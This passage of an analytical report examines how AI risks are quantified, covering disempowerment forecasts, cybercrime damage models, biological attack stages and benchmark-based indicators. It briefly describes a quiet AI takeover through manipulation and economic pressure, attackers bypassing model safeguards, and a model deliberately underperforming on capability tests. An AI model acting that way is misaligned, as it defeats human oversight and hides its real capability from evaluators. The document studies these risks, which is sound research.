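Researchers later turned the six premises into an interactive web model. Users set each probability with a slider, and the model displays the chance of reaching each successive stage. Users can also load the estimates of specialists whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median probability of existential catastrophe was 9.15%, though their estimates varied enormously and a few were reluctant to accept his division into steps. They largely agreed that the last premise was close to certain, so using disempowerment rather than existential catastrophe as the endpoint would barely change their estimates. The choice could matter more among people with less prior interest in the subject.

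The model also lets users replace each single probability with a range of possible values, weighted by how likely each is. As these ranges widen, the median chance of catastrophe based on Carlsmith's own estimates falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moves. To see why, suppose an outcome requires two independent steps, and the modeller thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The probability of the outcome is then 1%, 9% or 81%, with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if the modeller had entered 50% for each step. The model's builders argue that the mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is, and that the falling median doesn't show that ignorance makes the world safer.

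At a workshop on the model, participants objected to the $1 trillion stage. It fits a quiet takeover poorly, though it suits an AI that attacks infrastructure. An AI could gain resources legally while companies and ministries handed it more decisions, or it could use manipulation and economic pressure. Such a takeover might cause no measurable damage before it was complete, and the economy might even grow faster. Participants also asked whether money spent on defence against AI should count towards the trillion.

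This objection affects the final probability as well as the description of the stages. Suppose a user assigns a 3% chance to a quiet takeover that never causes $1 trillion of damage, in addition to the 5.1% that Carlsmith's premises give. If the user applies the dollar threshold literally, the fourth premise will exclude the quiet takeover, and no later premise can restore it. The model will then give 5.1% when the user believes 8.1%. Carlsmith can fairly answer that he offered the trillion only as an example of high impact, but without the dollar figure the fourth premise is much harder to check.

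The builders suggest a shorter version that merges the last three premises into one, the probability of a takeover if AI with the wrong goals exists. This version would include quiet takeovers, but it would remove the only stage at which people could see that something had gone badly wrong while they still had the power to respond.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys often combine death and disempowerment in one question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and gave three versions of such a question to different groups.

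| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% |

The median answer to the third version was 10%, twice the 5% for the first, though it should have been no higher. Every catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, and the first version also includes cases in which someone uses AI under their control to destroy humanity. AI Impacts had found the same medians in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular kind of disaster to mind and made it seem more likely. The answers predate several years of rapid progress in AI, but they still show how a question's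 wording can affect estimates of risk.

Answers to the combined question also don't show which outcome a respondent thinks is more likely. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment without extinction a 9% chance will answer 10%. So will one who gives extinction 9% and disempowerment without extinction 1%, though only the first thinks humanity would probably survive an AI catastrophe.

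Public discussion tends to drop the second half of the question, which covers permanent disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI, describes the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". In the 2023 survey, that figure is the median answer to the version of the question about human inability to control AI, and it includes futures in which everyone survives. Nobody can recover the probability of death alone from the combined answer, because it could be almost the full 10% for one respondent and close to zero for another.

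### Gradual disempowerment

Carlsmith's model requires AI systems that seek power, but people might also lose control without them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken economic and political institutions until a society can no longer recover.

Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, markets and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so ordinary people can withhold something the powerful want. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to satisfy people, even if every AI follows its instructions. Each replacement may make sense to the company or ministry that makes it, but the combined effect is dangerous,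 especially because influence in one field can help remove protections in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that weaken voters.

This process has no obvious moment of catastrophe to forecast, so Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for signs that it is under way. Two economic signs are AI's share of output, recorded separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of important company decisions that AI makes. In politics and culture, observers could track how far officials rely on AI to write and apply laws, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

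Economic indicators such as labour's share of income are stand-ins for the loss of power itself, which is harder to observe. Suppose that labour's share falls from 60% to 20% in two countries as AI takes over most work. In one country, citizens own the AI companies through a public fund and can still vote a government out. In the other, a few families own the companies and elections have become a formality. Labour's share is the same in both, but most people have lost power only in the second. A better set of indicators would also measure whether people can still reverse decisions, for instance by replacing a government or withdrawing an AI system from a public service. A modeller would still have to decide how far an indicator must move before the loss counts as a catastrophe, with no historical case of AI-driven disempowerment as a guide.

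### Democracies that become authoritarian

Researchers have been measuring political freedom for longer. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, scores countries from 0 to 10 in its Democracy Index, based on elections, civil liberties and other aspects of government. It classes countries scoring 4 or less as authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute used the index in its 2026 expert panel, asking how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already were.

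Without assumptions about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would also become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. Respondents who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, and would widen the range of possible political outcomes.

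The two forecasts don't show how much rapid AI progress raises the danger, because the one without assumptions is a typical number of countries, while the one for rapid progress is a 25% probability of an unusually high number. Someone could expect the total to remain at two and still see a 20% chance of it reaching four, in which case rapid progress would add only five percentage points. To estimate the increase, forecasters would have to give the probability of the same total with and without rapid progress.

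The threshold also excludes serious losses of freedom. A democracy whose score fell from 7.8 to 4.1 would lose nearly half its score but would not count as authoritarian. A country that slipped from 4.1 to 3.9 would count, though its residents might hardly notice the difference. Adding up the falls in score would avoid this problem, but it would treat many small declines as equivalent to one collapse.

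Counting countries also ignores how many people live in them. India and the United States together have about 1.8 billion inhabitants, and Italy and Canada about 100 million. If either pair became authoritarian, the forecasters would record two more countries, though the change would affect about 18 times as many people in the first pair. A modeller could instead count the people living under authoritarian rule. That figure would change with population even if no government changed, so it would be less useful for tracking political change, but it would measure the harm more directly.

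A major advantage of the Democracy Index is that anyone can look up the result in 2040. Its main disadvantage is that the authoritarian rule it records may not be permanent. Spain and South Korea both became democracies after decades of dictatorship. Two countries losing their freedom by 2040 would be a political disaster, but it would not show that humanity had lost control of its future.

### What the literature counts

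The AIxrisks review counted three outcomes as existential, according to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that becomes entrenched. Its researchers screened 3,184 documents and selected 58 that set out at least one complete path to such an outcome. They then sorted 95 scenarios into eight families and three broader groups.

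In the first group of outcomes, AI takes control of the future, either because one or more systems seize power or because people gradually hand it over. In the second, particular people gain power through an AI-supported totalitarian regime or through extreme inequality as workers lose their jobs. The third group covers dangerous inventions and automated war. Carlsmith's model fits in the first group, and a permanent human dictatorship, which belongs to the second, would count as zero in it.

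The news report assigns 60 scenarios to the first group, one to the second and three to the third, which adds up to 64 rather than 95. The figure of one is especially doubtful because the second group contains two families. The error matters because 60 scenarios of AI taking control would be 63% of 95 but 94% of 64. RBC-Ukraine also reports the researchers' warning that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how likely they are. Writers may describe AI takeover often because it worries them most, or because it has many variants.

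Such counts also depend on which work the researchers were willing to include. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, appears to describe the same project at an earlier stage. It includes work that explains how AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and excludes work on bias, privacy or misinformation that has no connection to existential outcomes. An account of AI helping to end democracy in two countries for 30 years would presumably not qualify, even if it explained the mechanism carefully.

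### Vague outcomes and omitted ones

Many people distrust forecasts of disempowerment because they can't tell what would count as disempowerment. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" by asking which outcomes those are. He also considers "AI" too imprecise a name for the hazard. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the unstated assumptions behind ideas about existential risk from AI. Carlsmith warns that his own premises are imprecise and that this could mislead people.

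A bet on whether humanity had lost control to AI would be harder to settle than a bet on extinction, which is a clear outcome. Suppose that in 2070 AI systems run most companies and draft most laws, and that people still vote but their elected leaders almost always follow the systems' advice. One forecaster says that humanity has lost control, and the other says that it has delegated tedious work and could take it back. Asking a government to overrule its AI on something important might help, but one success would not prove that it could always do so, and after a failure a later government might do better. Nobody could confirm that the loss was permanent without waiting indefinitely.

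A model that leaves out disempowerment because it is vague in effect gives it a weight of zero. Suppose a law that put all advanced AI under the control of one government would reduce the chance of mass death from 2% to 1% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 4%. The law would look beneficial in a model that counted only deaths. But if the dictatorship were half as bad as the mass death, the weighted risk would rise from 2.5 to 3 percentage points, and the law would do more harm than good. The same is true whenever the dictatorship is more than a third as bad as the deaths. People can reasonably disagree about how the two harms compare, so counting only deaths assumes an answer to a disputed question.

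Leaving disempowerment out of an analysis in effect counts it as zero. That is a good reason to include it, but not to trust any particular estimate of it. A guess of 4% can be better than zero and still be unreliable, and adding it to a better-founded estimate of deaths would make the total harder to check. It is better to report disempowerment separately, with its own definition and range of estimates. Forecasters can then settle the observable part, such as whether a country has become authoritarian or whether a government can still overrule its AI, and give a separate, openly speculative estimate of whether the change will last.

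## Economic damage as the outcome in models of AI-aided cyberattack

The main quantitative models of AI-aided cyberattack report harm in US dollars, an easier unit to work with than those available to modellers of disempowerment. Using dollars lets modellers add the losses from a million small frauds to those from one attack on a power station. The total looks more precise than it is, because it depends heavily on which costs the modeller includes and on whether AI also helps the defenders.

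### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible, mostly have precedents and seem likely to change with AI. In the second step they apply their three-term formula for risk, but split the frequency of attacks into two factors, attackers and attempts per attacker:

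annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In the third step, the modellers use crime statistics and past cases to estimate a baseline for each factor, which is its value in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. They then pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how much help a given AI system could provide. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to complete tasks of a certain difficulty. Finally, the modellers combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation and subtract the baseline to get the uplift.

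Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the damage. Suppose 20 groups each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by a fifth, the damage would more than double, to about $207 million.

The model calculates an attack's probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. An attacker has to get into a network, run malicious code, avoid detection and so on, and the model treats the attack as a failure if any necessary step fails. Experts estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. To find out whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.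 The test was very small, with only one reviewer, but few modellers try anything similar.

The method's unit of harm depends on the risk being modeled, and for cyberattacks the SaferAI team chose US dollars. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gives two reasons: the main harm from such attacks is economic, and a single unit keeps different scenarios comparable. The team acknowledges that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and can kill people when they hit critical infrastructure, but for simplicity it treats economic harm as an "all-encompassing metric". That description would be accurate only if the models converted every other harm into dollars, and none of the method's six steps does so. The omission hardly matters for email fraud but could matter a great deal for sabotage at a water plant.

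### Results from nine scenarios

The companion paper covers nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. In the risk models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified a freely available AI model.

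In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Expected damage rose further when the team assumed an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks the team used. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained most of the increase. AI made some attacks more frequent and others more likely to succeed or more damaging. It helped most with three steps of an attack: getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The team warns against using the exact figures for decisions.

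One reason for caution is that human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. For the other scenarios, the team prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both groups estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the human group's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

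The disagreement is so large because the model measures harm in dollars. If it reported only the probability that an attack succeeds, the two groups would nearly agree. A dollar figure also requires estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success. The two groups differ most on these factors, as do the human experts among themselves. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. If the humans are, the scenarios that rely on simulated experts probably understate the danger.

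The nine results also don't add up to the total cost of AI-aided cybercrime, because Murray and colleagues chose representative scenarios rather than a complete set. They concede that their selection favours attacks with precedents, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled an extreme case, a program that spreads by itself and destroys data. They identify the main obstacle as developing a rare kind of exploit that works on widely used systems without any action by the user. Their outcome is the economic damage that AI would add if it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits.

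### What the $500 billion baseline includes

To estimate how much cybercrime AI adds worldwide, a modeller needs to know how much there is already. Published estimates of the damage run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 of these estimates and noted that security companies have a commercial incentive to publicise large ones. They built their own estimate mainly from surveys of victims.

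| Component | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | about $200 billion |
| Direct losses and response costs of businesses | about $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | about $100 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |

The 90% interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers scaled up an American survey to get the worldwide figure for individuals and a British survey to get the one for businesses. The estimate therefore doesn't account for any difference between how criminals treat people in the United States and how they treat people in countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

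Lukosiute and colleagues count fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. They include stolen money, ransoms, repairs, legal fees, fines and compensation. They exclude stolen intellectual property, damage to reputation and business interruptions, because estimating such indirect costs takes more subjective judgement. If a ransomware attack shuts a factory for a month, the factory may therefore lose far more than they count.

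Espionage is an especially awkward case. Lukosiute and colleagues define cybercrime by method rather than motive, so their definition includes spying by governments. But a spy who copies the design of a jet engine takes no cash, so the estimate includes what the victim spends on investigating the theft and securing its network but not the value of the design.

Defence spending is a real cost of crime, so including it in economic damage is reasonable, but the total can then rise even when criminals steal less. For example, if companies spend an extra $50 billion on security and this prevents $40 billion of theft, the measured damage rises by $10 billion.

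Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital. The hospital pays a $2 million ransom and $3 million for repairs, and it loses $10 million from cancelled operations. Two patients die during the delay. The estimate would include only the $5 million for the ransom and repairs. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude all indirect costs, among which they list death and loss of quality of life as the health sector's equivalent of lost revenue. If the patients' families later won $1 million in compensation, the estimate would rise to $6 million, but it would count the deaths only as the amount the hospital had to pay. A modeller could price the deaths with the value of a statistical life, the sum that a policy analysis assigns to preventing one expected death, or report them in a separate column.

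Harm can also be measured by disruption. A report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks on the US power grid, listed on the research institute GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, defines a catastrophic attack as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without electricity, about 10,000 times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Counting person-days would give a blackout in a poor town the same weight as an equally large one in a financial district, but it would still leave out how many people died because their medical equipment lost power.

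### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, starts from the $500 billion and estimates how much a very capable AI model would add. The example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, and the calculation supposes that anyone can use it through a public interface. Anterola and colleagues divide existing cybercrime into ten types of attack. For each type they assume that AI adds some percentage of new attempts, and they multiply:

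added harm = existing attempts × percentage added × success rate of the new attempts × damage per success

The phishing estimate starts with an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 20%, or 16 million attempts. If 12% of these added attempts succeed and each success causes $10,000 in damage, the 1.92 million successes cause $19.2 billion in damage a year.

| Type of attack | Existing attempts a year | Attempts added by AI | Success rate of new attempts | Damage per success | Added harm |
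|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
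| Data theft from large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | 3,272 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows, which cover phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small companies, add up to $49.65 billion, or 73% of the $67.9 billion total, so the total mainly measures an increase in ordinary crime. The elite attacks include sabotage of critical infrastructure, which adds only about $7 million. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less skilled people into elite attacks and that most of them would fail. Someone who fears a cyber catastrophe is probably thinking of the attacks that contribute least to the total.

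Anterola and colleagues repeatedly describe their inputs as illustrative. They adjusted the baseline figures for the ten types until these summed to $500 billion, so the large share of common crime is a modelling choice rather than a finding. Some of the resulting figures look strange on their own. For example, the baseline contains 12 national-scale attacks a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10 billion each. This implies more than one successful attack a year, each as costly as the highest estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite for WannaCry, the 2017 worm.

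The formula also applies AI's help only to the new attempts. In phishing, for example, the new attempts succeed 12% of the time, while the existing 80 million still succeed 10% of the time. This assumes that established criminals don't use AI. If they did, and matched the newcomers' success rates in the first six rows of the table, they would cause another $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

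### Gross and net harm

The $67.9 billion is gross harm, because it counts how AI helps attackers but not how it helps defenders. AI can also filter fraudulent emails, find flaws before criminals do and speed up the response to an attack. Anterola and colleagues test the effect of defensive AI by assuming that it cancels part of the $49.65 billion. The total falls to $55.5 billion if it cancels 25%, $43.1 billion if 50% and $30.7 billion if 75%. Cancelling all of it would still leave $18.25 billion.

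Anterola and colleagues apply the credit to common attacks because they believe AI defence is most mature there. Large technology companies see patterns across huge numbers of attacks, whereas each criminal sees only their own. This is plausible, but Anterola and colleagues call it their own judgement and cite no measurement.

A more serious limitation is that the test counts defence only against harm that AI has added. A better email filter would also stop frauds that people commit without AI. If defensive AI prevented 14% of the existing $500 billion, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion, and if it prevented more, AI would reduce cybercrime overall. Lukosiute and colleagues consider a net benefit possible and say that finding out would take further modelling and data. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues can't show whether there is one, because its design rules out a result below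 zero.

An estimate of gross harm is still useful to a company deciding how to release a model, since the company may be able to give the model to defenders without giving it to everyone. Anterola and colleagues estimate $135.8 billion of added harm if anyone can download and modify the model, $39.3 billion if the public version has extra safeguards, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it. Vetting accounts for a more than 200-fold reduction from public access, but the researchers again assumed the multipliers behind that figure. They say only an independent audit could show whether a real vetting system keeps criminals out so effectively.

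### Which results depend on the assumptions

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from laws that apply it to a single incident rather than a year of small crimes. Their only strong claim is that, with public access, the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the $67.9 billion. The results for defence spending, the lower success rate and established criminals follow arithmetically from the same inputs.

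| Change in assumptions | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Baseline leaves out defence spending | $54.3 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels all added harm from common attacks | $18.25 billion |
| 20% of new attacks on large companies succeed, not 60% | $55.9 billion |
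| 8.4% of new attacks on large companies succeed | $52.4 billion |
| Established criminals use AI as well | about $164 billion |

The dollar amount varies twelvefold, but every figure is well above $1 billion. However, $1 billion is only 0.2% of the damage from existing cybercrime, so almost any noticeable help to criminals would cause more damage than that.

The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the individual steps, they got 8.4%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Combining this lower rate with the $100 billion baseline and complete success in defending against common attacks gives about $0.55 billion. The estimate falls below the threshold only when all three favourable assumptions are combined, so the claim about gross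 harm is fairly robust, but a claim about net harm would not be.

The same insensitivity makes the total a poor guide to which AI models are dangerous. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because the assumptions about common crime don't depend on that test. By this measure, earlier and much weaker models would also have exceeded $1 billion. They sensibly don't use the dollar total to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

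The result for vetted customers is easier to overturn. The estimated damage ranges from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion, depending on where existing cybercrime falls within its interval. If vetting let through only twice the assumed amount of misuse, the top of the range would pass $1 billion.

### Reported losses and what anyone could check

The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. The two figures cover different things, since the FBI mostly counts money that left victims' accounts and only knows about victims who complained. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound. The choice of baseline matters whenever a modeller expresses AI's effect as a percentage. The $67.9 billion increase is 13.6% of $500 billion, but 13.6% of reported losses would be only $2.3 billion.

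The 2026 expert panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims would report up to 2031. Reported losses suit a forecast because an agency publishes totals to check it against, but they can change even when crime does not. If victims reported 10% of their losses one year and 15% the next, the published total would rise by half even if criminals stole the same amount. AI might increase reporting if banks used it to alert more customers to fraud, or reduce it if victims never realised that a voice on the telephone was fake.

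Estimates of total losses avoid some of this bias but are too imprecise to reveal an increase of 13.6%. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could directly detect an incremental rise due to AI in data on total damage. This weakens the argument that models should count dollars because predictions in dollars can be checked against data and corrected. The data might show that a prediction of a tenfold rise was wrong, but probably not that a prediction of a 13.6% rise was.

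The separate factors may be easier to check than their product. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware group will launch many more attacks once AI can complete every task in one benchmark, and Murray and colleagues expect that security companies could detect an increase that large. They also propose publishing predictions before controlled experiments on how much AI helps attackers. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. Each of these checks could show that a model's assumptions about criminals were wrong, though none would measure damage.

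### Biological attacks in casualties, without a total

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula of attempts, success and harm but measure harm in casualties, which they regard as the natural unit for an attack on civilians with an infectious agent. Converting casualties into dollars would add another disputed number to the calculation, and the comparison with the law doesn't require it because the law has a limit for deaths as well as for money.

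They then decline to calculate a result because, in their view, there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has observed a complete success, and any casualty figure would be hypothetical. A cybercrime model can at least start from known attacks and surveys of victims. Experts on biological attack can refine their judgements through discussion, but they have no record of outcomes to check those judgements against.

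Anterola and colleagues provide the structure of a model, which divides an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading safeguards. An attacker must succeed at all six, but there are several ways to complete some stages. If there were three independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who could try all three would have a 27% chance, so a model that included only one would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

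They argue that AI's help with planning may change the overall risk little while the physical stages remain difficult. When the overall risk is the product of the stages' probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the argument works best if planning is already likely to succeed. Raising its probability from 80% to 100% would increase the overall chance by only a quarter, whereas raising a laboratory stage from 1% to 5% would multiply it by five. Anterola and colleagues point to signs that AI and laboratory automation are starting to make the physical stages easier, and warn against assuming those stages will stay difficult.

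The available experiments don't supply the missing probabilities. In a 2024 study, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams produced with and without language models, but it judged whole plans rather than each stage. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without a model, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and outsiders can't repeat the trials, so these differences may be noise.

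Righetti faced the same shortage of evidence but still published an estimate of expected deaths, with a 90% range whose top was about 250 times its bottom. Anterola and colleagues avoid false precision by giving no number for biological attack, but they apply a looser standard to cybercrime, where the increases in attacks are also their own assumptions. The survey-based baseline for cybercrime partly justifies this difference, since they could multiply it by those assumed increases. But a reader who sees $67.9 billion a year for cyberattack and no figure for biological attack could easily conclude that cyberattack is the greater danger.

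## Capability, compute and speed of progress measured in place of harm

Nobody can check a model of biological attack against attacks that have not happened, and cybercrime data are too coarse to reveal a rise of 13.6%. Developers and regulators still have to decide what to do about each new AI model, often before anyone outside the company has used it. Most therefore use a substitute that is easier to observe than harm, usually the model's performance on tests, the amount of computation used to train it, or the speed at which AI is improving.

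A developer can measure a proxy for harm, such as a capability score, before anyone gets hurt and use it to compare models. If two models solve 40% and 60% of the same hacking tasks, the developer can see the difference within a day. Estimates of the damage each could do might both range from $1 billion to $100 billion a year, which is too wide to justify treating the models differently. But comparing scores only helps if the higher-scoring model is also more dangerous, and the developer can't tell that from the scores alone.

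### Where nuclear regulators stop

Nuclear engineers have used stand-ins for harm for decades. They divide a full risk study of a reactor into three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, which is how often the fuel is expected to overheat and start to break up. Level 2 follows the radioactive material out of the building and estimates the large early release frequency, which is how often a large release is expected before people nearby have had time to leave. Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and contaminated land.

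The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines its safety goals by the risk to people. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and there is a similar goal for cancer. In day-to-day regulation, though, the Commission mostly looks at how often two events are expected to happen. Core damage should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than about once in 100,000.

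Multiplying the frequency of large early releases by the chance that one kills a nearby resident gives the risk that the goals limit. When the Commission set the goals, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. If a release would give the average nearby resident a 3% chance of an early death, one release in 100,000 years means a risk of 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the goal. If the chance were 10%, the same release frequency would mean a risk of 10 in 10 million, and the plant would miss the goal while still meeting its frequency limit.

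Regulators can stop at Level 2 because they already know roughly how much harm a release would cause. Reactor physics doesn't change from year to year, and analysts have carried out enough Level 3 studies to estimate that harm. Nearly every way a reactor accident could seriously harm the public also involves core damage, so a plant that prevents core damage prevents most of that harm. And the harm after a release depends heavily on the wind and the evacuation, so it is a poor measure of how well the operator runs the plant.

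Even in this favourable case, measuring an earlier step in place of harm leaves some harms out. A release limit that regulators derived from early deaths does not account for people losing their homes. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactor cores melted and radiation killed very few people, if any, but more than 150,000 people left their homes.

The justification is much weaker for AI. Core damage happens late in an accident, after several safety systems have failed, whereas an AI model's ability is a hazard present from the start. A high score on a biology test is therefore more like a measurement of how much fuel a reactor contains. AI also has no single event that most harm must pass through, since a model could contribute to fraud, sabotage, an epidemic or a loss of control by different routes. And no one knows AI's equivalent of the 3%. A measurement made this year would be out of date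 by next year, because attackers and defenders would both have changed their methods.

A closer counterpart to core damage would be an event further along the chain, such as a novice producing a working virus or an AI system breaking into a company's network without help. Some recent tests come close to this, so they deserve more weight than question-and-answer scores.

### From test scores to probabilities

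SaferAI's method for cyberattack tries to supply the missing conversion from ability to harm. It relies on key risk indicators, measurable properties of an AI system that a modeller can use to estimate a risk model's parameters. Murray and colleagues regard two kinds as the most comprehensive: red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. But both are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model that may be out of date within months. Reports of real incidents are too scarce, so they chose benchmarks, which are cheap and work on any AI model.

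A benchmark must meet three criteria before SaferAI will use it. It must be unsaturated, meaning the best AI systems still score well below the maximum, because otherwise the scores can't show which of two strong systems is better. Researchers must accept it as a meaningful measure, which Murray and colleagues judge by signs such as citations and use on well-known leaderboards. Its tasks must also be relevant to the risk, as confirmed by experts in the field who check that the tasks resemble what an attacker in the scenario would do.

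The first two of these requirements are in tension because a benchmark needs time to gather citations, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Developers also have the most reason to train for popular benchmarks, so a test may lose its value partly because researchers trust it.

The modellers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five that span the range. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest an AI can solve, and to estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to that AI could develop a given type of malware. A task counts as the hardest if the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten on it and on every easier task, and mostly fails on harder ones. The modellers then interpolate between the experts' answers.

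Suppose criminals without AI have a 10% chance of writing the malware, and the experts put that chance at 12%, 16%, 25%, 40% and 45% with help from an AI that can do each of five increasingly difficult tasks. An AI whose ability falls halfway between the third and fourth tasks would give them a 32.5% chance. If nothing else in the attack changes, expected damage is 3.25 times the baseline. This converts a test score into an estimate of financial damage, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

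The conversion assumes that an AI able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, which is often untrue of real systems. Murray and colleagues also encourage their experts to think about what else such an AI could do, so much of the information in the answers comes from the experts' imagination rather than the benchmark. The simulated experts were much more sceptical than the human panel about what a top score on one benchmark would mean in practice, because that benchmark consisted only of competition puzzles.

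If testers fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate in every scenario will be too low, and using better experts wouldn't correct the error. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter in a risk model that represented it explicitly.

### Indicators that expire

In the example above, an AI that solves all five tasks gets 45%, and a more capable successor also gets 45%, because the benchmark has no harder tasks. When an indicator saturates, the risk estimate therefore levels off while the underlying ability keeps rising.

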